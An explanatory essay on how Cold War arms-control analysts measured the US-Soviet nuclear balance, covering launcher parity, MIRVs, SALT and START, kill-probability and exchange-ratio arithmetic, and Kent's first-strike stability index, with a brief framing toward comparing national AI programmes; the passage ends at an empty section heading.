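# Stability-weighted measures of the nuclear balance, START II's ban on multiple-warhead land missiles, and what an AI balance should measure

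## Nuclear forces, multiple warheads and the idea of a first strike

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each built thousands of nuclear weapons that could reach the other's territory. From the late 1960s they negotiated over how many each should have, which required some way to measure the balance between them. The simplest measure was parity, meaning rough equality in whatever unit the negotiators chose to count. In the 1970s the unit was mostly the launcher, the silo or submarine tube that fires a missile. The other measure was how much either side could gain by striking first. It had more influence on American policy from about 1983, and it shaped START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The two measures can give different results, because two arsenals of equal size may be fairly safe or very dangerous depending on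 what the weapons are and where they are based. Anyone who compares national AI programmes faces a similar choice between counting computing power and assessing how exposed each programme is to a rival's attack or to a rival's use of a temporary lead.

### Three kinds of force

Both countries spread their long-range weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, a combination that Americans call the triad.

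An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, usually in a hardened underground silo. Ronald Reagan asked the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), usually called the Scowcroft Commission after its chairman, Brent Scowcroft, to settle the future of the American ICBM force. The commission rated the ICBM highly because it was the most accurate missile of its day, was easy to communicate with and retarget, arrived much sooner than a bomber, and cost little to run once bought. Its weakness is that a silo cannot move, so an attacker knows where to aim. For almost two decades that hardly mattered, because Soviet missiles were not accurate enough to destroy a silo. By 1983 the commission doubted that silos would stay reasonably survivable to the end of the century. A mobile launcher avoids the problem because the attacker has to track it or blanket a large area with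 warheads.

A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) gives up some of those advantages for concealment. A nuclear submarine can hide for months, so its missiles can be held until after an attack. In 1983 SLBMs were too inaccurate to threaten most hardened targets, though the commission expected that to change in the 1990s. Communicating with a submerged boat was also harder than communicating with a silo. Another worry was that a large submarine could carry around 200 warheads, which made it a very valuable target if anyone learned to find it.

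Bombers take hours to arrive, have to get past air defences, and are easy targets on the runway. But their weapons are accurate, and they are the only part of the triad that a government can recall, so they can take off on warning without committing the government to an attack.

These forces also protect one another, and a separate count of each does not show this. The commission worked through the timing of a Soviet surprise attack. Missiles from submarines close to the American coast would reach bomber bases quickly, while ICBMs from Soviet territory would take longer to reach the silos. If Soviet planners held back the submarine missiles so that both kinds landed together, American bombers would have time to take off once warning sensors detected the ICBM launches.

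If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles at the same moment, its warheads would hit American bomber bases more than fifteen minutes before they hit the first silo. Soviet planners could not count on an American president waiting that long to launch the ICBMs. Silos that look vulnerable when considered alone are therefore safer when the country also has a bomber force.

### How a MIRVed missile works

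A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. Its main rocket stages burn early in the flight and drop away, leaving a small manoeuvring stage, called the bus, which carries the warheads, a guidance computer and its own motors. The bus steers onto a path that ends at the first target and releases one warhead. It then shifts to a slightly different path and releases the next, repeating this until none are left. Its fuel limits how far apart the targets can be, generally to a few hundred kilometres.

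The United States deployed the first MIRVed ICBM, the Minuteman III, in 1970. It carried three warheads of about 170 kilotons each, while the previous model carried one of 1.2 megatons. MIRVed submarine missiles followed in 1971. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed ICBM in 1974 and its first MIRVed SLBM in 1979, according to *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the arms talks of the 1980s. One American motive was the missile defence around Moscow. A defender who shoots at individual warheads needs at least one interceptor for each, so every additional MIRVed missile forces it to buy several. Cost was another motive, because guidance systems are expensive and a few large missiles need fewer of them than many small ones.

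Smaller warheads could destroy the same targets because accuracy was improving, and a warhead that lands twice as close needs only about an eighth of the explosive power to do the same blast damage. This made counterforce, an attack on the other side's weapons rather than its cities, look much more practical. With one warhead per missile, an attacker uses at least one missile for every missile it destroys. If it aims two at each silo to be sure, it uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys the other side's. With MIRVs, an attacker can destroy more warheads than it uses. If it aims two warheads at a silo holding a ten-warhead missile and destroys the missile, it has used two warheads to eliminate ten.

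A silo-based missile with ten accurate warheads can threaten several enemy silos, but a single enemy warhead that gets through destroys all ten. The number of warheads lost to one such hit is the silo's target value. A high target value tempts an enemy to strike first, and in a crisis it also gives the owner a reason to fire early, before the missile is destroyed. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, relieves this pressure. A government confident that its submarines could retaliate can wait to find out whether a radar warning is real.

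### The forces in 1983

The commission published these figures in April 1983:

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | nearly 1,400 | 1,047 |
| ICBM warheads | over 5,000 | about 2,150 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 62 | 34 |
| SLBMs | 950 | 568 |
| SLBM warheads | almost 2,000 | about 5,000 |
| Heavy bombers | about 150 | about 330 |

The Soviet bomber figure leaves out the Backfire, a medium-range aircraft whose status the two sides disputed. The American figure combines about 270 B-52s and about 60 smaller FB-111s.

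The Soviet Union had nearly 2,350 missiles and the United States had 1,615, but each country's missiles carried roughly 7,000 warheads in total. The more important difference was in how the two countries deployed their warheads. *Negotiating Primacy* cites American estimates for 1980 that put 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads on land-based missiles (ICBMs) and 20 percent on submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs). For the United States the shares were 24 and 50 percent, and bombers carried much of the rest.

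The commission concentrated on the threat to American silos. It judged that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all 1,047 of them with only part of its ICBM force, and that the United States could not do comparable damage with all of its own. That judgement relied on an estimate of Soviet accuracy that may have been too high. *Negotiating Primacy* reports that Soviet engineers had trouble making their MIRVs accurate enough for counterforce, and that Washington did not know this. If every silo had been destroyed in 1980, the United States would have lost only about a quarter of its strategic warheads, whereas the Soviet Union would have lost about three quarters.

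### A war that both sides start

The worry about striking first is older than MIRVs. It took shape among academics who met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1960, and its best-known statement is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. Michael Krepon recalls in *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) that the book set three aims for arms control: to avoid a war that neither side wants, to hold down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war came anyway. Reducing the number of weapons might or might not serve those aims.

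Schelling and Halperin started from the speed and power of the new missiles. If war was coming, the side that struck first could destroy much of the enemy's force and suffer far less in return. Both governments could see this, so each had reason to keep its forces ready to go first or, failing that, to be "a close second". But to the other side, this readiness looked a lot like preparation to attack. That side would raise its own readiness, which would seem to confirm the original fear. The result could be "a war that both sides started", each convinced that the other was about to attack.

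The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, explains why even a peaceful government might strike first. Once it believes that war is close to certain, it compares striking first with striking second rather than with peace. Its decision therefore depends on how much better it is to strike first than second, and on how likely it thinks war is.

A small calculation makes the point. Let P be the value a government places on continued peace, F the value of a war it starts, S the value of a war the enemy starts, and p the probability it assigns to an enemy attack. Striking first looks better than waiting when

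F > pS + (1 − p)P, which is the same as p > (P − F) / (P − S).

Suppose a government values peace at 0, going first at −60 and going second at −100. With these invented values, it strikes once it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 percent likely. If both sides' missiles are then placed where a first strike can hardly damage them, so that going first is worth −95, the threshold rises to 95 percent. A false alarm or a frightening rumour is then much less likely to make either side strike. Jervis notes that early writers on arms control left out P, the value of peace. If a government expects peace to go badly for it and values it at −30, say, the original threshold of 60 percent falls to about 43 percent, even though the weapons haven't changed.

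Schelling and Halperin called a situation stable when the reasons against starting a war outweigh the reasons for it on both sides, and when that balance is "reasonably secure against shocks, alarms and perturbations". Later writers split the idea in two. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain enough from a first strike to be tempted in a crisis. Arms-race stability means that neither has a strong incentive to build more or better weapons. Their 1961 book contains the substance of both ideas, but *Negotiating Primacy* points out that it doesn't use those exact terms. Secure retaliation links the two, because if neither side can hope to take away the other's second strike, each has less to gain from further improvements in accuracy or missile defence.

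They therefore recommend that governments favour weapons that are better at retaliating than at achieving surprise, and protect or hide those weapons. Governments might also agree to limit accuracy, or to ban defences that could stop the weak, disorganised retaliation left after a successful first strike. Such defences can make striking first more attractive, because a shield that would leak badly against a full attack may work quite well against what remains of a force that has already been hit.

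Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in the journal *Daedalus*, argued that a first-strike advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. Two countries with identical forces can therefore be in serious danger if those forces are accurate and easy to destroy. Schelling also warned that stability is hard to judge. A reconnaissance satellite may warn a defender or find targets for an attacker, and a missile submarine may be a secure means of retaliation or a way to get close for a strike without warning. Experts will disagree about such cases, and new technology can overturn their answer within a year. Unlike a count of silos, which anyone can check, a judgement about stability depends on assumptions that each side has an interest in distorting.

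Crisis instability is also only one route to war. Jervis observes that the early literature showed how it could cause a war but seldom compared it with other causes. The usual example of a war caused by mutual fear is 1914, though historians still dispute that explanation. In 1939 war followed British efforts to conciliate an aggressive state, and fear of a first strike had little to do with it. Some strategists even thought that too much stability could be bad for the United States, because if neither side could sensibly start a nuclear war, Moscow might not believe an American threat to start one in defence of Western Europe. Jervis answers that limited fighting can escalate beyond either side's control, so the threat keeps some force even when nobody would carry it out deliberately. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a local Soviet officer had an American U-2 reconnaissance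 aircraft shot down against Moscow's wishes.

### The treaties, 1972 to 2026

The first strategic arms agreement capped missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs. The number of warheads could therefore grow while the number of silos to target stayed roughly the same, and Schelling recognised that this made a first strike more attractive. The main agreements are listed below.

- 1972, SALT I: the ABM Treaty restricts missile defences, and an Interim Agreement caps land- and sea-based missile launchers.
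- 1979, SALT II: the two sides agree limits on launchers and on warheads per missile, but the United States never ratifies the treaty.
- 1991, START I: Washington and Moscow agree the first major cuts in both delivery vehicles and warheads; the treaty expires in December 2009.
- 1993, START II: the United States and Russia agree to ban MIRVed ICBMs, but the treaty never takes force.
- 2002, Moscow Treaty: the two countries set a limit on deployed strategic warheads, which New START later replaces.
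- 2010, New START: the two countries limit themselves to 1,550 deployed warheads each under the treaty's counting rules; it takes force on 5 February 2011, Russia suspends participation in February 2023, and the treaty expires on 5 February 2026.

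## The case for equal numbers

SALT I did not set equal numbers. Its Interim Agreement, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, froze each side's missile launchers for five years at about the level it had already reached or was building towards. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives these limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
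| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| SLBM tubes, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| SLBM tubes, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

A country had to dismantle an older launcher for every new submarine tube it added between the starting level and the ceiling. Silos plus the starting number of tubes come to 1,710 launchers for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The agreement did not limit warheads, and it did not cover bombers, where the Americans were ahead.

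The Nixon administration defended the gap by pointing to what each side was building. American briefing notes from that month, the *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), estimated that Soviet shipyards were turning out eight or nine missile submarines a year. At that rate the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 of them within five years, with more than 1,000 missiles, while the next American class could not be ready before 1978 even if rushed. On this view the United States gave up very little by accepting the freeze. The notes conceded that Soviet leaders perhaps had no plans to add ICBMs anyway. Testimony reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) criticized the argument for comparing the agreed levels with a presumed future without an agreement and leaving out the balance when the talks began.

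### Jackson's demand for parity

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State who distrusted détente, did not want the next treaty to repeat the pattern. In August 1972 he asked the Senate "what is wrong with parity" if it meant that each side had the same number of land-based and sea-based missiles. Michael Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) collects Jackson's statements. The amendment urged the president to seek a treaty that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones. The Senate passed the amendment in September by 56 to 35.

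Jackson's amendment was advice, although the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), a film from the later ratification fight, described it as requiring the next treaty to be equal. Krepon thinks the amendment was deliberately vague. Hardly any senator could oppose equality in principle, and Jackson, as the amendment's champion, could later judge whether a treaty had achieved it.

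Jackson was less settled on what should be equal. On 3 August he spoke of ICBMs and sea-based missiles. On 11 August he wanted equal launchers with an allowance for throw-weight, the useful weight a missile can send toward its targets, and by 7 September he had added intercontinental bombers. The choice of unit determined who was ahead, since in 1972 the Soviet Union led in launchers and the United States led in warheads and bombers. Jackson put the Soviet advantage in missile payload at four to one, according to a summary of his statement by the State Department's Office of the Historian. He also warned that the freeze allowed the Soviet Union to multiply its warheads. So Jackson, the best-known American advocate of equal numbers, already knew that counting launchers left out something important.

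The administration had told Congress that American technology made up for the Soviet lead in launchers. Jackson replied that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers", and the administration then backed his amendment. A *Baltimore Sun* editorial, reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), noted that the Pentagon was nonetheless seeking an advantage in technology. The Pentagon was leaking plans for multiple warheads able to hit missile silos, and its spokesman said that since the agreements ruled out superiority in numbers, "we are recommending technological superiority". He denied that the aim was a first-strike force.

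### The ceilings of 1974 and 1979

Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings at Vladivostok in November 1974. On 10 December, Henry Kissinger, Ford's secretary of state, gave the Soviet ambassador a written version, which survives as the Office of the Historian's *Aide-Mémoire*. Each country could have up to 2,400 delivery vehicles (ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers) and 1,320 MIRVed missiles. Neither could build new ICBM silos. A bomber carrying bombs or short-range missiles counted once, but each missile it carried with a range above 600 kilometres counted as a separate delivery vehicle.

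Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, keeps the equal total and adds limits nested inside it:

- 2,400 launchers and bombers of all kinds, falling to 2,250 from 1 January 1981;
- within that total, 1,320 MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles;
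- within the 1,320, 1,200 MIRVed missiles;
- within the 1,200, 820 MIRVed ICBMs.

The negotiators had dropped the rule that counted each long-range cruise missile separately, so a bomber carrying twenty of them now counted as one, the same as a silo.

The Senate never approved the treaty, but the United States kept to its limits as a matter of policy for several years. In May 1986 Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of not keeping to them. He announced that the Soviet threat would determine the shape of American forces from then on (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

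### Why count launchers, and why equally?

Negotiators counted launchers partly because satellites could see them. Silos don't move, and missile submarines are hard to build in secret. Under SALT II each side checked the other by "national technical means", chiefly its own satellites and other sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors or hide things from them. This avoided the need for inspections inside Soviet missile bases, which Moscow would have resisted.

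Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile in a closed silo carried. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces with its agreed interpretations, therefore counted missiles by type. Once a country had flight-tested a type with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one. All the ICBM launchers around Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in the Soviet Union also went into the MIRVed total, and any launcher converted later had to look different from the outside if it held a MIRVed missile. These rules could overstate a country's MIRVed force, but they let each side do the counting on its own.

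Equality was also easy to explain at home. Near the end of the Vladivostok talks, Ford told Brezhnev that their joint document would have to refer to equivalence in both missiles and MIRVs. The published statement (copy in the Ford Library) promised both sides the same "agreed aggregate number" without saying what it was. Ford could announce equal ceilings before anyone had debated whether 2,400 was too many. A leader who accepts a smaller number has to argue about bombers, bases and guidance systems, as Nixon's officials found in 1972.

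This advantage had limits, though, because equality in one unit does not settle an argument about which unit to use. SALT II gave both countries the same ceiling at every level, and Jackson still judged that it fell badly short. The treaty barred both sides from building new silos and from converting existing ones for heavy ICBMs, so the Soviet Union kept its heavy missiles and the United States could not build any of its own. Critics in Washington attacked the treaty for leaving the Soviet lead in throw-weight intact.

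Another argument is that a visible deficit could do harm through how others perceive it, even if it made no difference to the outcome of a war. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces believed in 1983 that nuclear forces could not be separated from the rest of world politics. If they could, it accepted, an imbalance would matter little unless it was large enough to tempt someone to attack. But it feared that if Soviet leaders saw the trends moving their way, they might take risks in a crisis that the West could not match, and use the appearance of superiority to put pressure on other countries.

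Kissinger drew the same distinction at Vladivostok. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford wanted Brezhnev to accept a limit of 200 MIRVed heavy missiles. Kissinger said that whether the Soviet Union had 200 or 300 "would make no difference as regards the strategic equation", but that the limit would help politically in the United States. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger offered to bet that the Soviet Union would never MIRV more than 200. By the Commission's count, it had 308 MIRVed SS-18s by 1983.

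The problem with an argument about perceptions is that the people who make it also help to create those perceptions. When a senator says publicly that 1,710 launchers against 2,358 means inferiority, allies and opponents become more likely to believe it.

Equal totals also left each government free to choose its own forces. Under both the Vladivostok terms and SALT II, each side could decide the mix within its ceilings. The Soviet Union could keep relying on land-based missiles while the United States relied on submarines and bombers. The Commission disliked launcher limits but agreed with this part of the case. It expected simple totals to last longer than detailed rules about force structure, whose effects nobody could foresee. SALT II's limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs already restricted that freedom, and it affected the Soviet Union more because it kept most of its warheads on land.

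### "Equality and equal security"

Soviet negotiators had their own formula, "equality and equal security", which appears in the Vladivostok terms and the preamble to SALT II. Jackson could accept the first half. The second half allowed for circumstances that a count of launchers omits. According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, the Soviet side had proposed earlier in the SALT II talks to include American "forward-based systems", the shorter-range nuclear weapons that could reach Soviet territory from bases in Europe and Asia. The Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States. Two countries with 2,400 long-range weapons each would be equal in number, but one of them would also face shorter-range weapons based nearby.

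The two halves diverged in the talks over bombers. Ford offered to give up air-launched missiles with a range above 3,000 kilometres if Brezhnev accepted the limit on heavy missiles. Brezhnev objected that this was not equal security, because bombers with shorter-range missiles could still fire from beyond Soviet air defences and had the range to cover the entire country. Ford couldn't see the strategic difference. Each of those missiles would count against the 2,400, so putting one on a bomber would mean giving up a land-based missile that could reach the same targets.

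Ford was thinking about the total and Brezhnev about where an attack would come from. After a break of almost an hour they dropped both restrictions. The forward-based systems also stayed out of the count, but as a concession to Moscow's second principle, Kissinger promised a letter stating that the United States did not intend to use its base at Rota, Spain, for nuclear-armed submarines after 1983.

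### What the launcher count rewards

When a treaty limits the number of launchers, a government can still put more warheads on each one. The Commission blamed launcher limits for encouraging both countries to build the largest missiles they could and fill them with warheads. Large missiles also saved money, which gave both countries another reason to build them.

It is hard to say how much of the growth in warheads the treaties caused. The United States had begun deploying MIRVs for other reasons two years before the SALT I freeze, so the freeze probably strengthened an existing pressure to add warheads.

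SALT II's negotiators knew about the problem and limited the number of warheads per missile. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. Each side was allowed one new type of ICBM, which could carry up to ten warheads. Submarine missiles could carry up to fourteen, and bombers could carry an average of up to 28 long-range cruise missiles.

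These numerical limits were so generous that two countries could have been equal by the treaty's main measure while one had about eight times as many weapons as the other. One country could have filled its quota with 820 ten-warhead ICBMs, 380 fourteen-warhead submarine missiles, 120 bombers with 28 cruise missiles each, and 930 single-warhead missiles, for a total of 17,810 weapons. The other could have had 2,250 single-warhead missiles. Neither government planned anything like this.

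Two forces can also both become more dangerous while staying equal. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, with one warhead per missile. If one attacks with two warheads per silo, it uses all its missiles to hit 500 silos, and the other side still has at least 500 missiles. Now suppose both countries put ten warheads on every missile. The attacker can aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 silos by firing only 200 missiles, which leaves it 800 missiles with 8,000 warheads. The two countries still have equal numbers of launchers, but each now has much more to gain from striking first and much more to fear from being struck first.

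The obvious remedy is to spread the same warheads over more silos, but the treaties hindered this. SALT II banned new fixed ICBM launchers. Even without the ban, a country that replaced one ten-warhead missile with ten single-warhead missiles would have had ten launchers counted against its limit instead of one.

### Counting warheads instead

Someone who believes in parity can accept all of this and measure parity in warheads. If a treaty holds both sides to the same number of warheads, a ten-warhead missile counts as ten, and its owner gains nothing under the treaty by putting many warheads on one missile. A country that wants to spread its warheads over more missiles can do so without giving any up. The Commission proposed a limit of this kind, on warheads of roughly equal explosive power.

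The change makes verification harder. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so negotiators have to assign a number to each missile type. A missile may carry fewer than that number, which lets its owner add more later. Negotiators also have to agree on a number for each bomber, an issue they had to settle again in START I. Brezhnev's complaint about geography also still applies, because an equal number of long-range warheads leaves out weapons based near Soviet borders.

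A warhead limit also doesn't stop countries from putting many warheads in one place. It removes the treaty's reward for doing so, but the practice still saves money. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, one on 100 missiles and the other on 1,000, with each missile in its own silo and all silos equally strong. At two warheads per silo, the second country needs only 200 warheads to attack all of the first's silos. The first would need 2,000 to attack all of the second's, twice as many as it has.

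## How vulnerability to a first strike is calculated

An attacker with 1,000 warheads can cover 100 silos far more easily than 1,000, but the number it would destroy also depends on the warheads' accuracy, explosive power and reliability. What the attacker gains depends on what the silos hold, and the retaliation it suffers depends partly on weapons based outside silos. American analysts developed measures for each step of this calculation, from simple ratios to an index that compares how badly a country would fare by striking first and by striking second.

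### Warheads per aimpoint and target value

Two of the ratios are easy to confuse. Target value is the number of warheads the defender loses with each silo destroyed, while warheads per aimpoint is the attacker's usable warheads divided by the number of separate places it has to hit. The two ratios are equal when both countries have identical forces. If each has 500 silos with three warheads in each, it can aim 1,500 warheads at 500 silos, or three per silo, and the enemy loses three warheads with each silo destroyed.

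The forces of 1983 were not identical. The launcher and warhead totals published by the President's Commission on Strategic Forces give these averages for land-based missiles:

| | American silos | Soviet silos |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy ICBM warheads per aimpoint | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Average target value | 2.1 | 3.6 |

American silos were easier to cover, but the average Soviet silo was worth more to whoever destroyed it.

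According to the commission, only the 550 Minuteman III missiles in the American force were relatively accurate, so only their 1,650 warheads count as usable against silos. That is 1.2 warheads for each Soviet silo, and even those could seriously threaten only a small share of Soviet hardened targets.

Averages also hide the most tempting targets. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who became an analyst at the RAND Corporation, breaks down the 1983 forces in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). He lists 308 Soviet SS-18s with up to ten warheads each. Less than a quarter of the Soviet silos therefore held about half of the ICBM warheads. The United States had about seven ICBM warheads for each of those silos, but it lacked accuracy.

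A country can raise both ratios without building more warheads. If the two countries with 500 three-warhead missiles move their 1,500 warheads onto 250 missiles, warheads per aimpoint and target value both double from three to six.

Cutting warheads may not make a first strike less effective if the number of silos falls faster than the number of warheads. In 1988 the defence analyst Jeffrey Record, in *Without Mobility, START Won't Go*, objected to a draft treaty that would reportedly have limited each side to 1,500 ICBM warheads. The United States had 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, and the Reagan administration wanted 50 more. Those 100 missiles would have carried 1,000 of the permitted warheads.

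If all the American missiles had stayed in silos and three-warhead Minuteman IIIs had filled the rest of the allowance, the United States would have had about 266 silos facing 1,500 Soviet warheads. That is 5.6 warheads per silo, a worse ratio than in 1983. If it had kept mostly single-warhead Minuteman IIs instead, it would have had about 566 silos and a ratio of 2.7.

### One warhead against one silo

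The standard formula for a warhead's chance of destroying a silo uses two distances. The lethal radius is how close the warhead has to land. The median miss distance, which specialists call the circular error probable, is the radius of a circle around the target inside which half of the warheads fall. Then

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / median miss distance)²).

If the lethal radius equals the median miss distance, half the warheads land close enough and the probability is 0.5. If it is twice the median miss distance, the exponent is 4 and the probability rises to about 0.94. These figures assume that the missile works. Multiplying by a reliability of 0.85 lowers the 0.94 chance of destroying the silo to about 0.8.

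Call that overall figure K. If an attacker sends two warheads and their failures are independent, then

kill probability for two warheads = 1 − (1 − K)².

The silo survives only if both warheads fail. With K at 0.8, the probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so the kill probability is 0.96. This holds only if the warheads come from different missiles. If one missile carries both and breaks down, neither arrives, so the kill probability can't exceed that missile's reliability of 0.85.

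Accuracy matters more than explosive power because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Kent recalls in the RAND memoir that he used this relationship when the Air Force's missile office proposed an improved Minuteman. The office wanted to raise the warhead's yield from 250 to 400 kilotons and reduce the median miss distance by a factor of 1.2. The larger warhead would have multiplied the exponent in the formula by 1.37 and the better guidance by 1.44, together nearly doubling it. Kent told the Air Force's chief of staff that most of the benefit came from the guidance, while the great majority of the cost came from the new warhead.

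### The same 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles or 1,000

Suppose two countries have the same number of missiles and 1,000 warheads each, all in silos, and K is 0.8 for every warhead. The exchange ratio is the number of warheads an attack destroys divided by the number it uses.

| Force on each side | Attack | Warheads spent | Warheads destroyed | Exchange ratio | Attacker has left | Defender has left |
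|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 missiles with ten warheads | One per silo | 100 | 800 | 8.0 | 900 | 200 |
| 100 missiles with ten warheads | Two per silo | 200 | 960 | 4.8 | 800 | 40 |
| 1,000 missiles with one warhead | One per silo | 1,000 | 800 | 0.8 | 0 | 200 |

An attacker with ten-warhead missiles fires 20 of them and destroys 96 silos, which leaves it with 800 warheads and the enemy with 40. If the missiles carry one warhead each, the attacker fires all of its missiles and the enemy still has 200 warheads.

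When an attacker sends one warhead to each silo, the exchange ratio is K multiplied by the target value. At a K of 0.8, the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses whenever the average silo holds more than 1.25 warheads. Even if each silo holds a missile with only three warheads, the ratio is 2.4.

But an attacker may care more about limiting retaliation than about getting a high exchange ratio. In the table, the best ratio comes from sending one warhead to each ten-warhead missile, which leaves 200 warheads for retaliation. Sending a second warhead to every silo lowers the ratio to 4.8 but leaves only 40. A third would use another 100 warheads to destroy only 32 more, though a government that mainly feared retaliation might still send it.

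These are also averages. Even with two warheads per silo, the chance of destroying all 100 silos is only about 2 percent.

### Counting what a missile could carry

The example treats all warheads as identical, but real ones differ in yield, and a missile may carry fewer than it has room for. Kent had proposed a way around this at a Harvard and MIT seminar in the early 1960s, before MIRVs. He suggested limiting total destructive power, which he defined as the number of weapons multiplied by their yield to the power of two-thirds, because number and yield are combined the same way in the silo formula.

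In his illustration, each side is allowed 800 units of this destructive power. It can put eight units on each of 100 large missiles or one unit on each of 800 small ones. If both sides choose small missiles, each has the same total power as it would with large ones, but only an eighth as much for each aimpoint on the other side.

Several people at the seminar objected that nobody could verify the yield of a Soviet warhead. Kent replied that satellites could measure a missile's length and width, which give its volume, and that two countries with similar technology would get similar power from the same volume. That assumption can fail if one country's engineers design better warheads or guidance. But as the RAND memoir fairly points out, a limit on the number of missiles doesn't account for their size.

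In 1984 Kent and two RAND colleagues, Randall DeValk and Edward Warner, published a version of the idea for an arms-reduction proposal called build-down. Their unit was the standard weapon station. Each missile counted as either a number of stations based on its size or the number of warheads its owner had tested on it, whichever was larger.

The figures in the RAND memoir work out to about one station per 400 kilograms of throw-weight for a MIRVed missile and one per 500 kilograms for a single-warhead missile. An SS-18 therefore counted as 20 stations, although it carried at most ten warheads, and a Minuteman II counted as 1.4. A bomber's count was based on its take-off weight and doubled if it carried long-range cruise missiles.

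| Mid-1983 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Actual or estimated weapons | 10,200 | 8,700 |
| ICBM stations | 2,622 | 11,185 |
| SLBM stations | 6,368 | 2,515 |
| Active bomber stations | 4,666 | 2,286 |
| Total stations | 13,656 | 15,986 |

The United States is ahead by 1,500 weapons and behind by 2,330 stations. About half of that deficit comes from counting the disputed Backfire bomber.

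A weighted count affects vulnerability only indirectly. Under an equal ceiling, a country that scraps one SS-18 frees enough stations for 14 missiles the size of a Minuteman II, which would give an attacker 14 silos to hit instead of one. But a station on a hidden submarine counts the same as one in a silo, so two countries with equal totals can have very different forces left after an attack. As far as Kent knew, no treaty ever adopted the station as a unit.

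### The cost of going first and the cost of going second

Kent turned the comparison Jervis describes between striking first and striking second into a calculation for whole arsenals. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) say that first-strike stability exists if neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. This is narrower than crisis stability, which also depends on stress, false information and misjudged intentions. Kent left those out because he didn't think anyone could put numbers on them.

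The calculation begins with a hypothetical attack on the other side's forces. The attacker first targets submarines in port, which offer the best return per warhead, followed by bombers on the ground and missiles in silos. The last targets are areas of sea or sky where submarines or bombers might be, and the attacker may decide that these aren't worth the warheads.

Each side can then use its remaining weapons against what Kent called "value", meaning the other country's population, war industry, leadership and forces for fighting abroad. Each additional weapon does less damage than the last, because the most valuable targets are hit first. According to an estimate in the RAND memoir, 2,000 weapons could destroy about 80 percent of American value but only about 55 percent of Soviet value, which was more spread out.

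For each country,

cost = damage suffered + 0.3 × (1 − damage inflicted).

The last term treats an undamaged enemy as a cost, though a smaller one than damage at home. In 1989 Kent and his colleague David Thaler combined the costs into a single index, in RAND's *First-Strike Stability*:

index = (American cost of going first / American cost of going second) × (Soviet cost of going first / Soviet cost of going second).

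A country's fraction is one if striking first would not reduce its cost, and zero if striking first would eliminate that cost. A fraction of zero makes the whole index zero. Kent used the index to compare forces and didn't treat any particular value as safe.

The ten-warhead example needs a rule for converting warheads into damage. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a Los Alamos report by Gregory Canavan (1997), gives a simple one. If each side has 1,000 targets of value, damage = 1 − e^(−W/1,000), where W is the number of warheads that hit them. As before, the attacker sends two warheads to each silo.

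| | Going first | Going second |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads received on value | 40 | 800 |
| Damage suffered | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Damage inflicted | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Cost | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Each side would lose about a fifth as much by striking first as by striking second, so the index is about 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04, which is close to the worst possible value.

If each country adds 1,000 warheads on submarines that the enemy cannot find, the silos remain just as vulnerable and the exchange ratio is still 4.8, but the victim can retaliate with 1,040 warheads instead of 40. The cost of going first rises to 0.70, the cost of going second to 0.94, and the index to 0.55.

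In the example with 1,000 single-warhead missiles and no submarines, the attacker uses all its warheads on silos and has none left for other targets. The cost of going first is therefore 0.48, while the cost of going second is only 0.25. The index is 3.8, although Kent describes it as lying between zero and one. That range holds only if going first is never worse than going second. Canavan also gets values above one when warheads are unlikely to destroy their targets.

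The index also leaves out how likely each government thinks an attack is. In the earlier calculation of when a frightened government would strike, going first was worth −60 and going second −100. If those values apply to both sides, the index is 0.36. Better-protected missiles made going first worth −95, which raises the index to 0.90. But the threshold for striking in that calculation also depended on the value of peace, which the index leaves out.

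### What the index found

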